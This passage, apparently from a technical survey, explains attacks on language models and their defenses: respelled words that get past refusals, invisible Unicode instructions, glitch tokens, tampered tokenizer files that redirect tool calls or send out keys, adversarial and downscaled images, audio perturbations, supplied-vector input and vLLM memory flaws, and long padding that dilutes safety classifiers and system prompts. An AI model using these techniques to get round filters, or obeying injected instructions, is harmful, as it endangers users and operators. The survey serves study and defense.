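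Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for deliberately fragmented prompts and found none. Their scanner caught nearly all heavily altered test prompts but only 30% of those with three inserted spaces, so it could have missed lighter changes. Companies may also train on private data that includes such prompts. Other results also suggest that safety training doesn't cover these inputs. The models identified a fragmented word in 30% to 60% of trials, and changing a word related to the harm weakened refusals more than changing a neutral one. With up to 200 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the harm-related word got past the refusal for 41% of requests, compared with 13% for a neutral word.

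An ordinary user can't read the logits, so they have to guess where to put the spaces. On Qwen-3-4B, random spaces reversed the gap for 29% of requests, compared with 86% for the guided search. Randomly scrambling letters reversed it for 88%, about the same as the search. Fully harmful answers were much harder to get than a reversed first token. On the same model, no single type of spelling change produced fully harmful text for more than 3% of 200 requests.

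Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap by retraining the models with half of the harmful training requests respelled. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to copy sample refusals, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer a refusal to a harmful reply. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests and how often attacks with up to 200 respellings succeeded, by the looser of two criteria for harm.

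| Model | Attack success: before / DPO / SFT | Harmless requests refused: before / DPO / SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 35.5% / 6.0% | 7.2% / 7.2% / 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 28.0% / 30.5% | 11.2% / 10.8% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 11.0% / 8.5% | 4.4% / 3.6% / 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 11.0% / 7.5% | 8.0% / 8.0% / 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 18.0% / 1.5% | 6.0% / 5.6% / 66.8% |

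DPO helped only Mistral. When the researchers repeated that training with four random seeds on a smaller dataset, one run ended at 37%, above the starting point. SFT protected Llama and Gemma largely by making them refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so heavier retraining might work better. Absolute success rates differed by up to 18 percentage points between judge models.

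Letting the model reason before it answers looks more promising. With reasoning turned on, attack success on Qwen-3-4B fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, because the model often wrote out the intended word and then refused. Results from small models that answer immediately probably exaggerate the risk for models that reason first.

Another option is to train models on varied splits of normally spelled text. Ghosh and Jyothi found that this made models less sensitive to unusual splits in several languages, even with only English training data. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports gains against deliberately chosen splits. Both results are for ordinary language tasks and don't establish that refusals would improve too.

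### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most screens don't display. One deprecated block, the tags, mirrors the printable English characters, so a person can write sentences in it that readers won't see. Since 2024, security researchers have documented that several leading models follow instructions written this way, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which normally change how the preceding character looks. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) attached sequences of them to forbidden requests.

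*Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026), an overview from the security company HiddenLayer, explains how a model can read hidden text. Tokenizers rarely have tokens for the uncommon characters that make up this text, so they use tokens for each character's individual bytes. DeepSeek's tokenizer uses three or four tokens per hidden letter. The first ones hardly vary, and the last ones indicate the letter.

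How often models act on hidden text depends heavily on whether they have tools and an explanation of the encoding. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. With neither tools nor an explanation, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, which makes decoding easy, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. Compliance reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases, but only when the prompt also explained the encoding.

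The stranger who emails the office manager can't write the system prompt, so the low figures apply to him. The newest model in the test was GPT-5.2, and later models may decode hidden text more readily. Still, hiding an instruction gains him little if the manager reads only the summary. He gains more if she copies a paragraph from his email into her own request, because the model then receives the hidden instruction between the user's role markers.

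### Glitch tokens

Developers build the vocabulary from one sample of text and train the model on another. A string can be common enough in the first sample to get its own token but so rare in the second that training hardly adjusts its embedding. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that trigger erratic output, to this kind of under-representation.

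*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one test for 17% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B for 12%. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, and a user would never notice most of these failures, but a few matter in practice. A model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts.

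Anyone who supplies text can include a glitch token, but its effect is hard to predict without trying it on the same model. Yeung reports that such tokens could once make a model stop early or reveal its system prompt, but that they often have minimal impact today. They are still useful for getting a particular string past a blocklist.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can break other words that need that merge. When Tang and colleagues removed the merge for "rastructure" from Qwen's tokenizer, "Infrastructure" split into three tokens and failed the tests. Their method leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token's ID with a tested alternative split. Across ten models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens and damaged no normal ones. Because the model then receives nonstandard splits, an operator who adopts this method should also check that refusals still work.

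### When a filter and the model split text differently

Many services check incoming text with a separate, smaller model, which may have a different tokenizer. Yeung describes TokenBreak, an attack that adds a letter to the front of words the filter relies on. In one common tokenizer, an extra letter split "instructions", normally a single token, into three unrelated fragments. The filter no longer recognizes the word, while the main model treats it as a typo and still interprets the sentence correctly. Both users and content authors can use this attack. Yeung gives an example but no success rate.

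A filter can miss requests that are split into unusual tokens even when it shares the main model's tokenizer. Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, a filter that uses Llama 3's tokenizer, on the unusual splits they had found for Llama 3. The share of AdvBench requests it missed rose from 3% to 16%. A service can protect the filter by passing it plain text, which the filter will split in the standard way, but the main model would still receive the unusual tokens.

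Filters can still stop many respelled requests. When Li and colleagues put Llama-Guard-3 in front of two of their models, attack success fell from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral. The share of harmless requests refused rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

### Normalization and re-tokenization

A server can normalize text before tokenizing it, for example by removing hidden characters and converting look-alike letters and digits to ordinary ones. Graves recommends removing the tags block but warns against removing all zero-width characters, because some Indic scripts and combined emoji need them. Li and colleagues found that normalization restored 60% to 100% of the refusals lost to unusual capitals or to digits in place of letters. Inserted spaces are harder to correct because a program can't easily tell whether a space belongs in a sentence. Normalization restored none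 of the refusals lost to them in four of the five families, although some of these counts were very small.

The filter and the model should also receive the same normalized text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns that unusual input can create a mismatch between a string and its tokens, so that a filter that checks only one of them misses forbidden content.

If an interface accepts token numbers, the server can convert them back into text and tokenize it again, which replaces any unusual split with the standard one. Geh and colleagues note that this loses information when different numbers stand for the same string, and they counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. When retokenizing, the server must still keep special-token parsing off for message text. Accepting only text is simpler, but it takes token-level access away from developers who need it.

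Re-tokenization does nothing about fragmented words. The fragments are already the standard tokens for the altered spelling.

### A changed tokenizer file

The tokenizer also converts the model's output back into text, using a file that lists the string for each token number. If the file's supplier changes the string for the token "Friday" to "Monday", the model can correctly process a stranger's email requesting delivery on Friday and choose the right token number, but a manager reading the output will see that the stranger wants delivery on Monday.

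*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), also from HiddenLayer, demonstrated more harmful versions on models that call tools. Changing one string was enough to send web requests through an attacker's server, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a second tool call to every legitimate one. In one demonstration, the added call sent out passwords and access keys stored on the machine. The substitution happens whenever the model produces the altered token and requires no change to the weights. The attack works in three common file formats, including GGUF. Fine-tuning normally keeps the vocabulary, so models derived from the altered one inherit the change.

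To carry out this attack, someone must supply the tokenizer file or break into the host and overwrite it. Users and content authors can't do it through anything they write. A supplier can also combine it with the template attack, since the tokenizer often includes the chat template, as *BadTemplate* (2026) describes.

Divyanshu observes that security scans focus on malicious code, leaked secrets and altered weights, and recommends integrity checks and signatures for the whole model package. The hash check for templates also works for tokenizer files. GGUF files take more work because compressing the weights legitimately changes the hash of the whole file, so the checker has to extract the vocabulary and compare it separately. A check at download won't catch someone who overwrites the file later, unless the server repeats the check each time it loads the model.

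Developers can also check the text after decoding, just before a tool uses it. A list of permitted web addresses would block a redirected request even if nobody had noticed the altered file, but it wouldn't help the manager whose summary gives the wrong day.

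## Images, audio and supplied vectors

Suppose the stranger attaches a photograph of the goods to his email. A tokenizer can't split a photograph, so a model that accepts images needs another way to turn it into vectors.

### From pixels to vectors

Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, takes images of 896 × 896 pixels, so the software first resizes the photograph. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it then cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 588 numbers. The patch embedding multiplies this list by a trained matrix:

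$$z_j = W p_j + b$$

Here $p_j$ is the list for patch $j$, $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training, and $z_j$ is the resulting vector. A vision encoder, itself a transformer, then combines information across patches. Gemma 3 averages the encoder's output over blocks of 4 × 4 patches, which leaves 256 vectors. A final matrix, the projection, converts these to the same length as the language model's token vectors.

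A word's vector is looked up in a table, while an image's vectors are calculated. The language model then handles both the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, puts patch vectors in the context as it would any other token's embedding. In Gemma 3, the stranger's photograph would take up 256 positions, and every later position could attend to them.

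The number of visual tokens for an image of a given size depends on the model. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 for Qwen2.5-VL and 784 for its successor, Qwen3-VL. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from several encoder layers into later layers of the language model, in addition to the visual tokens at the input.

Audio is processed in a similar way. The software typically cuts a recording into short slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. An audio encoder turns these measurements into vectors, and a projection converts the vectors into a form the language model can take as input.

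### Why pixels are easier to search

An attacker who changes text has to swap one token for another, such as "Thursday" for "Friday", with no intermediate values to choose from. An image of 896 × 896 pixels has about 2.4 million color values, each from 0 to 255, and he can change any of them by as little as 1. This shifts the encoder's output slightly, in a direction he can compute using calculus.

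Researchers usually write the search like this:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\ f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The attacker starts from an ordinary image $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the encoder $f$ produce nearly the same vectors for $x + \delta$ as for a target image. No color value may change by more than $\epsilon$, often 16 out of 255. At each step, the attacker computes for all color values at once whether raising or lowering each one would bring the vectors closer to the target's, then changes each value slightly in that direction.

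The search requires the encoder's weights. Providers of closed models keep theirs private, so attackers run the search on public encoders and rely on the result transferring to the hosted model.

### Text inside an image

The simplest way to influence a model through an image is to write words in it. The model may treat these words as instructions, and a filter that checks only typed messages misses them.

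Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested whether this helps a jailbreak. They rendered 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on a white background and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. Three of the models were hosted, with their guardrails turned off. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Typed text | Image, best font size | Image, 6-pixel font | Image, heavy blur |
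| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that typed prompts worked much better on GPT-4o and Claude than pictures of the same text. Earlier work on open-weight models had suggested that such pictures get around safety training, with success rates as high as 82.5%. In the newer tests, the success of image prompts rose quickly up to a font size of 10 to 12 pixels and then leveled off, which suggests that the model mainly needs to be able to read the words. Turning the text by 30 degrees roughly halved success on Mistral and Claude but made no difference on GPT-4o. In all these trials the user asked the model to obey the image, which the manager would have no reason to do.

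A person looking at such an image would also notice the words, so Ding, Xia and colleagues made them faint in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They overlaid the text on a photograph and added a perturbation optimized to push the encoder's output toward the same words, keeping the total change within 16 out of 255. They optimized the perturbation on three public encoders, then asked hosted models to caption 100 of the images. The attack aimed to make the model write a particular sentence, such as a suggestion to search for a website, and succeeded on 74% of images with GPT-4o, 53% with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini-2.5 and 7% with Claude-4.5.

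These captions often only resembled the sentence. A judge model scored similarity from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.3 counted as a success, and the average on GPT-4o was 0.34. In a second, more convincing test, the attack aimed to make the models answer "None of the above" to questions about an image. It worked in 82% of cases on GPT-4o, with an average similarity of 0.82, and in 2% on Claude-4.5. Without the perturbation, the faint text had little influence unless the user asked about text in the image.

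### What downscaling reveals

Many services shrink large images before the encoder receives them. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of pixels in the large one:

$$y = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Bicubic interpolation, a common method for resizing images, computes each new pixel from 16 neighboring pixels and gives a few of them much more weight than the rest. Suppose all 16 have a brightness of 20 and one of them has a weight of 0.3. If the attacker raises that pixel to 220, the average brightness of the patch in the large image rises by only 12.5, but the pixel in the small image goes from 20 to 80. By brightening such pixels across a dark area, the attacker can make words appear only after the service has shrunk the image.

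Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on hosted products. In one case, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which showed no preview. The hidden instruction made a connected tool email the user's calendar data to the attacker, which also depended on a default configuration that approved the tool's actions without asking. Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions through to Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, but reports no success rates.

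A content author can plant such an image, but he first has to find out how the service shrinks pictures, because the resampling weights differ between algorithms and even between software libraries. Trail of Bits did this by submitting test patterns, so the content author would probably need his own account with the assistant to prepare the image.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related attack that depends less on the exact algorithm. They trained an image generator to hide words in textures such as foliage or cloth, so that the words become readable when fine detail disappears. They shrank 300 of these images from 512 to 64 pixels across and asked four hosted models what text they could see. An attack succeeded if the model reported the words in the small version but missed them in the large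 one. The success rates were 60% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54% for Gemini-3-Flash.

At 128 pixels the average fell from 59% to 18%, and at 336 pixels to 6%. Gemma 3 takes images of 896 pixels, so this version of the attack matters only where a service shrinks images drastically. Models also rarely acted on the words they read. When the researchers put the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini-3-Flash detected the hidden text in 68% of trials but took a relevant action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% in the baseline. For GPT-4o, the rate of relevant actions was 3.7%, compared with a baseline of 1.7%.

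### Perturbations that replace the picture

An attacker can make the model misinterpret an image without using words. For example, he could send a photograph of a crushed crate that the model describes as intact.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public models to optimize each of 1,000 images toward a different target picture, changing pixel values by no more than the usual limit of 16 out of 255. In August 2026 they submitted the results to new hosted models. They counted an attack as successful when a judge model gave the captions of the altered image and the target picture a similarity of at least 0.5. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of images with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

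*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average of 77.1% on ten commercial models, using a different method. The attack also got unsafe images past content moderation. More reasoning effort seemed to help against respelled requests, but it gave no reliable protection here and sometimes strengthened the attack. That is probably because the model reasons from vectors that already contain the mistake.

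Claude resisted attempts to make it produce a chosen sentence in the tests by Ding and colleagues, but attacks can still change the scene it describes. M-Attack, an older method that both teams used for comparison, got Claude-4.5 to produce text resembling the chosen sentence for at most 6% of images, but it changed the scene that Claude Sonnet 4.6 described for 42.5%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the model versions and success thresholds differ. Still, a model that rarely produces injected text may not describe pictures reliably.

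### Audio

The same search works on sound. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports, for each target phrase, a single perturbation that an attacker can add to many different recordings. One phrase was a command to unlock a door. On recordings not used in the search, average success ranged from 73% to 93% depending on the phrase, and random noise never triggered the phrases.

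*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its attack transferred to three hosted commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral. Two of them are closely related to models that anyone can download, so the researchers could search for working audio on almost the same model. The third, Voxtral Small, shares its audio encoder with a smaller model but uses a different language model. The attack transferred there too, although getting the model to produce an exact link was difficult. The researchers only sent recordings that had already worked on a local model, so the hosted results are weak evidence of how well a first attempt would work.

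Audio preprocessing may also be vulnerable. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk abstract, names audio transformations as another possible route for injection.

### Ready-made vectors

Some servers let an API caller skip encoders and tokenizers and submit vectors directly, which engineers call prompt-embedding input. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes the input as a table with one row per position, each row as long as the model's own token vectors. NVIDIA lists several ordinary uses, such as storing the vectors of frequent prompts or converting a confidential prompt before it leaves the customer's network.

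vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* points out that a model isn't limited to the vectors in its vocabulary table. A caller can therefore submit vectors that correspond to no word in any language. If he has the weights of the same model, he can search for useful ones as he would search for pixels, without having to keep the change invisible.

A text filter can't check a request made of supplied vectors because it contains no text. In Dynamo, a serving framework from NVIDIA, the front end checks that the data has a valid encoding and size, then passes it on without tokenizing it. The protection for role markers also fails, because a caller who knows the model's weights can submit the vector of a real marker. Filters on the model's output still work, since the output is text.

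vLLM operators have to switch the feature on, and the documentation warns them to do so only for trusted users. The stranger can't use it, and the manager normally can't either.

### The code that opens the files

Software decodes an upload before the model computes anything, and an attacker can target that software with a malformed file. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in vLLM as CVE-2026-22778. When a caller sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the decoding library's full error message, which included an address in the server's memory.

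Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that an attacker who corrupts memory doesn't know where the program is. The leaked address cut the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine it with a separate memory error in a JPEG2000 image decoder to run his own code on the server, which would make him a host intruder. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The attacker has to receive the error message, as an API caller would. If the stranger sent a broken image, the message would go to the assistant's developer.

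Supplied vectors led to a longer series of repairs. vLLM accepted them as sparse tensors, a format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. The server expands a sparse tensor by writing each number at its stated position. If a position is negative or too large, the server writes outside the memory set aside for the tensor. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains that PyTorch, which vLLM relies on, had stopped checking positions by default in version 2.8.0. A caller could crash the server this way and possibly run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw as important because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in.

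According to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-56340, the fix in version 0.11.1 only turned the feature off by default. Servers with the feature turned back on still lacked the check until version 0.13.0.

The check later turned out to have a gap, according to *vLLM*, an entry in the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. PyTorch has one switch for the check, shared by the whole program. vLLM saved the switch's setting, turned it on, expanded the vectors and restored the old setting. If a request contained two sets of vectors, the server could process them at the same time. The first could finish and turn the switch off while the server was still expanding the second. The gap affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0, again only with vector input enabled, and the entry rates it as medium severity.

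### Defenses

Trail of Bits recommends that services defend against downscaling attacks by limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking images at all. A service that has to shrink them should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools. A preview is easy to add but only helps if someone looks at it, and nobody does when an assistant processes attachments on its own. The company therefore puts more weight on asking the user to confirm before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

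Automatic cleaning barely affects the attack images made by Zhao and colleagues, which succeeded 68% of the time without it and 67% to 69% of the time after blurring, compression or resampling. The researchers instead built ScaleGuard, a detector that compares an image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears only in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% after they retrained the attack to evade it. It rejected none of 110 clean images, but it has to examine ten versions of every upload, and the researchers didn't measure the delay this causes.

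A preview doesn't reveal small perturbations, because the altered photograph looks normal at any size. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning such images before passing them to six hosted models. JPEG compression lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 80%, and the best method, a trained purifier called DISCO, lowered it to 59%. If a decision depends on what a photograph shows, a person should look at it.

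Vector input is easier to handle because most applications don't need it, so the operator can leave it off. Operators who do need it can limit it to trusted callers on a separate server running vLLM 0.26.0 or later. For media files, operators can replace the decoder's error messages with a generic one, so that a future decoding error doesn't expose another memory address to a caller.

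## Attention and position

By this point every piece of the input, including the stranger's photograph, has become a vector at a numbered position. Attention moves information between these positions.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices that training has fixed. The results are the position's query, key and value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

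The layer compares the query of one position with the keys of the others to work out how much to take from each. What it takes is their values. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and without the division softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is

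$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is called a head, and another matrix combines the heads' outputs. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, has 32 heads in each of its 16 layers, so it computes 512 weights for every pair of positions.

Before softmax, the model applies a causal mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes after $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, no position receives information from a later one.

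The stranger's words determine the keys and values at the email's positions, and through them the email can affect everything the model computes at later positions. It can't change the three matrices or any vector at an earlier position. If the developer puts instructions before the email, it can't influence their vectors, but the instructions are further from the reply. A reminder after the email is closer to the reply, but its vectors may contain information from the email. An API caller chooses the order of the text, while only a file supplier or a host intruder can change the matrices.

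### Position encoding

The dot product alone contains no information about word order. In the first layer, "Friday" would have the same key at the start of the email as at the end. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, solves this by adding a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Llama models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

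$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

so the score depends on the distance between two tokens and on their content. If a pair turns 10 degrees per position, tokens at positions 47 and 50 end up 30 degrees apart, exactly like tokens at positions 1,047 and 1,050. That pair comes full circle after 36 positions, which is why different pairs turn at different speeds.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) compares small models with both kinds of encoding. In three of these models, the average attention weight on a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than on a token 5 positions back.

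The stranger can't choose position numbers, but a longer email pushes the reply further from the system prompt.

### Dilution

Suppose a head should pick up one token in the developer's instructions. That token has a score of 5 and $n$ other tokens each have a score of 0. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

which is about 0.60 with 100 other tokens, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.0015 with 100,000. If real heads worked like this, anyone could drown out a system prompt by writing a lot.

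*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that some dilution is unavoidable. If a head's scores stay within fixed limits, every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But those limits can be wide. To keep the important token's weight at $c$, its score has to exceed the others by

$$\Delta = \ln n + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For the important token to keep a weight of 0.60, the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores has to grow from about 5 at $n = 100$ to about 12 at $n = 100{,}000$. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth. The attention formula allows a trained head to give irrelevant tokens strongly negative scores, and with a gap of 20 the important token would have over 99.9% of the weight at $n = 100{,}000$. With a gap this large, it would keep nearly all the weight at any context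 length people use. The same paper studies replacements for softmax that give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the important token's weight.

Irrelevant tokens don't all score the same, either. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat their scores as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The important token then has to compete with the highest of $N$ draws, which grows roughly like

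$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ that is about 3.0 for 100 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000. $N$ counts only tokens that a head could mistake for the right one, so twenty sentences about other delivery dates could harm the summary more than twenty pages of a novel. The theorem describes a single idealized head, but the experimental results are consistent with it. At a fixed length, accuracy fell most when the distracting sentences had the same format as the fact the model had to find.

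### Safety classifiers on long text

Developers train and test safety classifiers almost entirely on short inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers on the result, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 25% in the longest. Their accuracy on safe texts barely changed. WildGuard's detection rate for unsafe passages fell from 86% to 0.1%, partly because it often stopped giving a readable verdict, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's only fell from 84% to 69%.

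Length and dilution both increase in this test, so a control used copies of the unsafe passage as filler instead of Wikipedia text. In the control, detection fell from 85% to 67.5%. Length alone reduces detection somewhat, but the harmless filler causes most of the loss.

For six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues also measured the attention weights at the position where the model gives its verdict. The average weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew 128-fold. In the simple example above, the same growth, from $n = 256$ to $n = 32{,}768$, would reduce the weight by a factor of about 80, so dilution is much weaker in trained heads than the example suggests. Even so, the logit for "unsafe" fell relative to the logit for "safe". In the control, the weight on unsafe text rose with length.

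In tests on texts of 8,192 words or more, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when the researchers let the classifiers see only the unsafe passage, and fell to 24.0% when they showed the same amount of random filler instead. Detection rose by 6.4 points when they multiplied the attention on the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that responded to it most consistently. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention in the responsive heads therefore contributes to the failure, but increasing it improved detection less than a third as much as removing the filler did.

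Users and content authors can both exploit this, since they only need room to write. They can also choose where to put the unsafe passage. Classifiers detected it better at the very beginning or end of a user's message than in between, and the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words.

The obvious defense is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, classify each one, and reject the whole text if any piece is classified as unsafe. This improved the six classifiers' scores by an average of 22 points over five benchmarks when the piece size was chosen by the text's length, but it requires more computation. Dividing the attention scores in selected heads by a number below 1 before softmax, which sharpens attention, improved the classifiers' scores by 13 points and added almost no computation.

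Checking pieces separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 pieces of 256 words. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 72% of harmless texts that long. The main test may understate this problem because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia text that their filtering classifiers flagged. The method also improved a combined measure of misses and false alarms when the filler was chat logs, source code or Chinese text. An operator should still measure false alarms on its own documents before using the method.

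### A system prompt far from the attack

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used Qwen3.5-4B to test whether distance weakens a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. They placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak, then ran the same padded jailbreak without a system prompt for comparison.

The system prompt helped at short distances, but its benefit shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model resisted the jailbreak less often with the system prompt than without it. Padding also affected resistance when there was no system prompt. The model resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536. Without this baseline, readers would have attributed some of the drop caused by long padding to the system prompt.

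The researchers suspected that the system prompt receives less attention as the distance grows. This is plausible, but they didn't measure attention weights, and such dilution doesn't explain all of the result. A prompt that the model ignores should have no effect, so something else must push the model below the baseline. In addition, three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, which carries a running summary forward and has no softmax to dilute. The test used only two jailbreak templates, because padding alone strongly changed the results of the other attacks.

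A user can easily add this kind of padding. The stranger can add it through a long email, though the developer can limit the email's length. Lowet and Kurzeja propose replacing the prompt with either a small set of added weights or a learned change to the vectors. Both act at every position, so their effect doesn't depend on distance. These defenses worked at all tested lengths, but the versions Lowet and Kurzeja recommend raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Only someone who controls the model can install them.

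### Where injected text works best

Models generally retrieve facts from the beginning or end of a long input more accurately than from the middle. Some tests suggest that injected instructions work best at the end. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which used language models to review scientific papers, instructions inserted at the bottom of a paper influenced Gemini-3-Flash much more than those at the top or in the middle. The instruction's wording mattered even more than its position. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports higher success rates for injections in later fields of a tool's response and for those an agent encountered early in its task.

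The effect of position varies by model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested documents designed to plant entries in an agent's long-term memory, with an injection defense switched on. For entries meant to change Kimi-K2.6's behavior, the attack worked 61% of the time near the beginning of the document and 58% in the middle, but only 6% at the very beginning and 3% at the very end. For GPT-5.5, the success rate ranged from 3% to 8% across positions.

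The kind of document also affects whether a model follows instructions placed in it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, put identical instructions in different files for a coding agent to read. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in README and TODO files as in code or data files. This behavior is understandable, since people normally put instructions in TODO files. It also fits the finding that models infer a text's role partly from its style.

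A content author can choose any of these placements within the material he controls. Because the most effective placement varies between models, a developer can't make untrusted text safe just by moving it elsewhere in the prompt.

### Attention hijacking

Some attacks depend on attention much more directly. GCG, a widely used method, automatically searches for a short string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a forbidden request. The search needs the model's weights, but an attacker who has a working string can type it like any other text. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) investigates what these strings do inside the model, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

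In the final sequence, the forbidden request comes first, then the nonsense suffix, then the few template tokens that end the user's message and open the reply. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, setting the attention scores to $-\infty$ as the causal mask does. Blocking the template tokens almost always made the attack fail, while blocking other groups rarely did. The template tokens' attention to the suffix still mattered most when the researchers wrote a compliant opening for the reply themselves, so the suffix does more than produce a first word such as "Sure".

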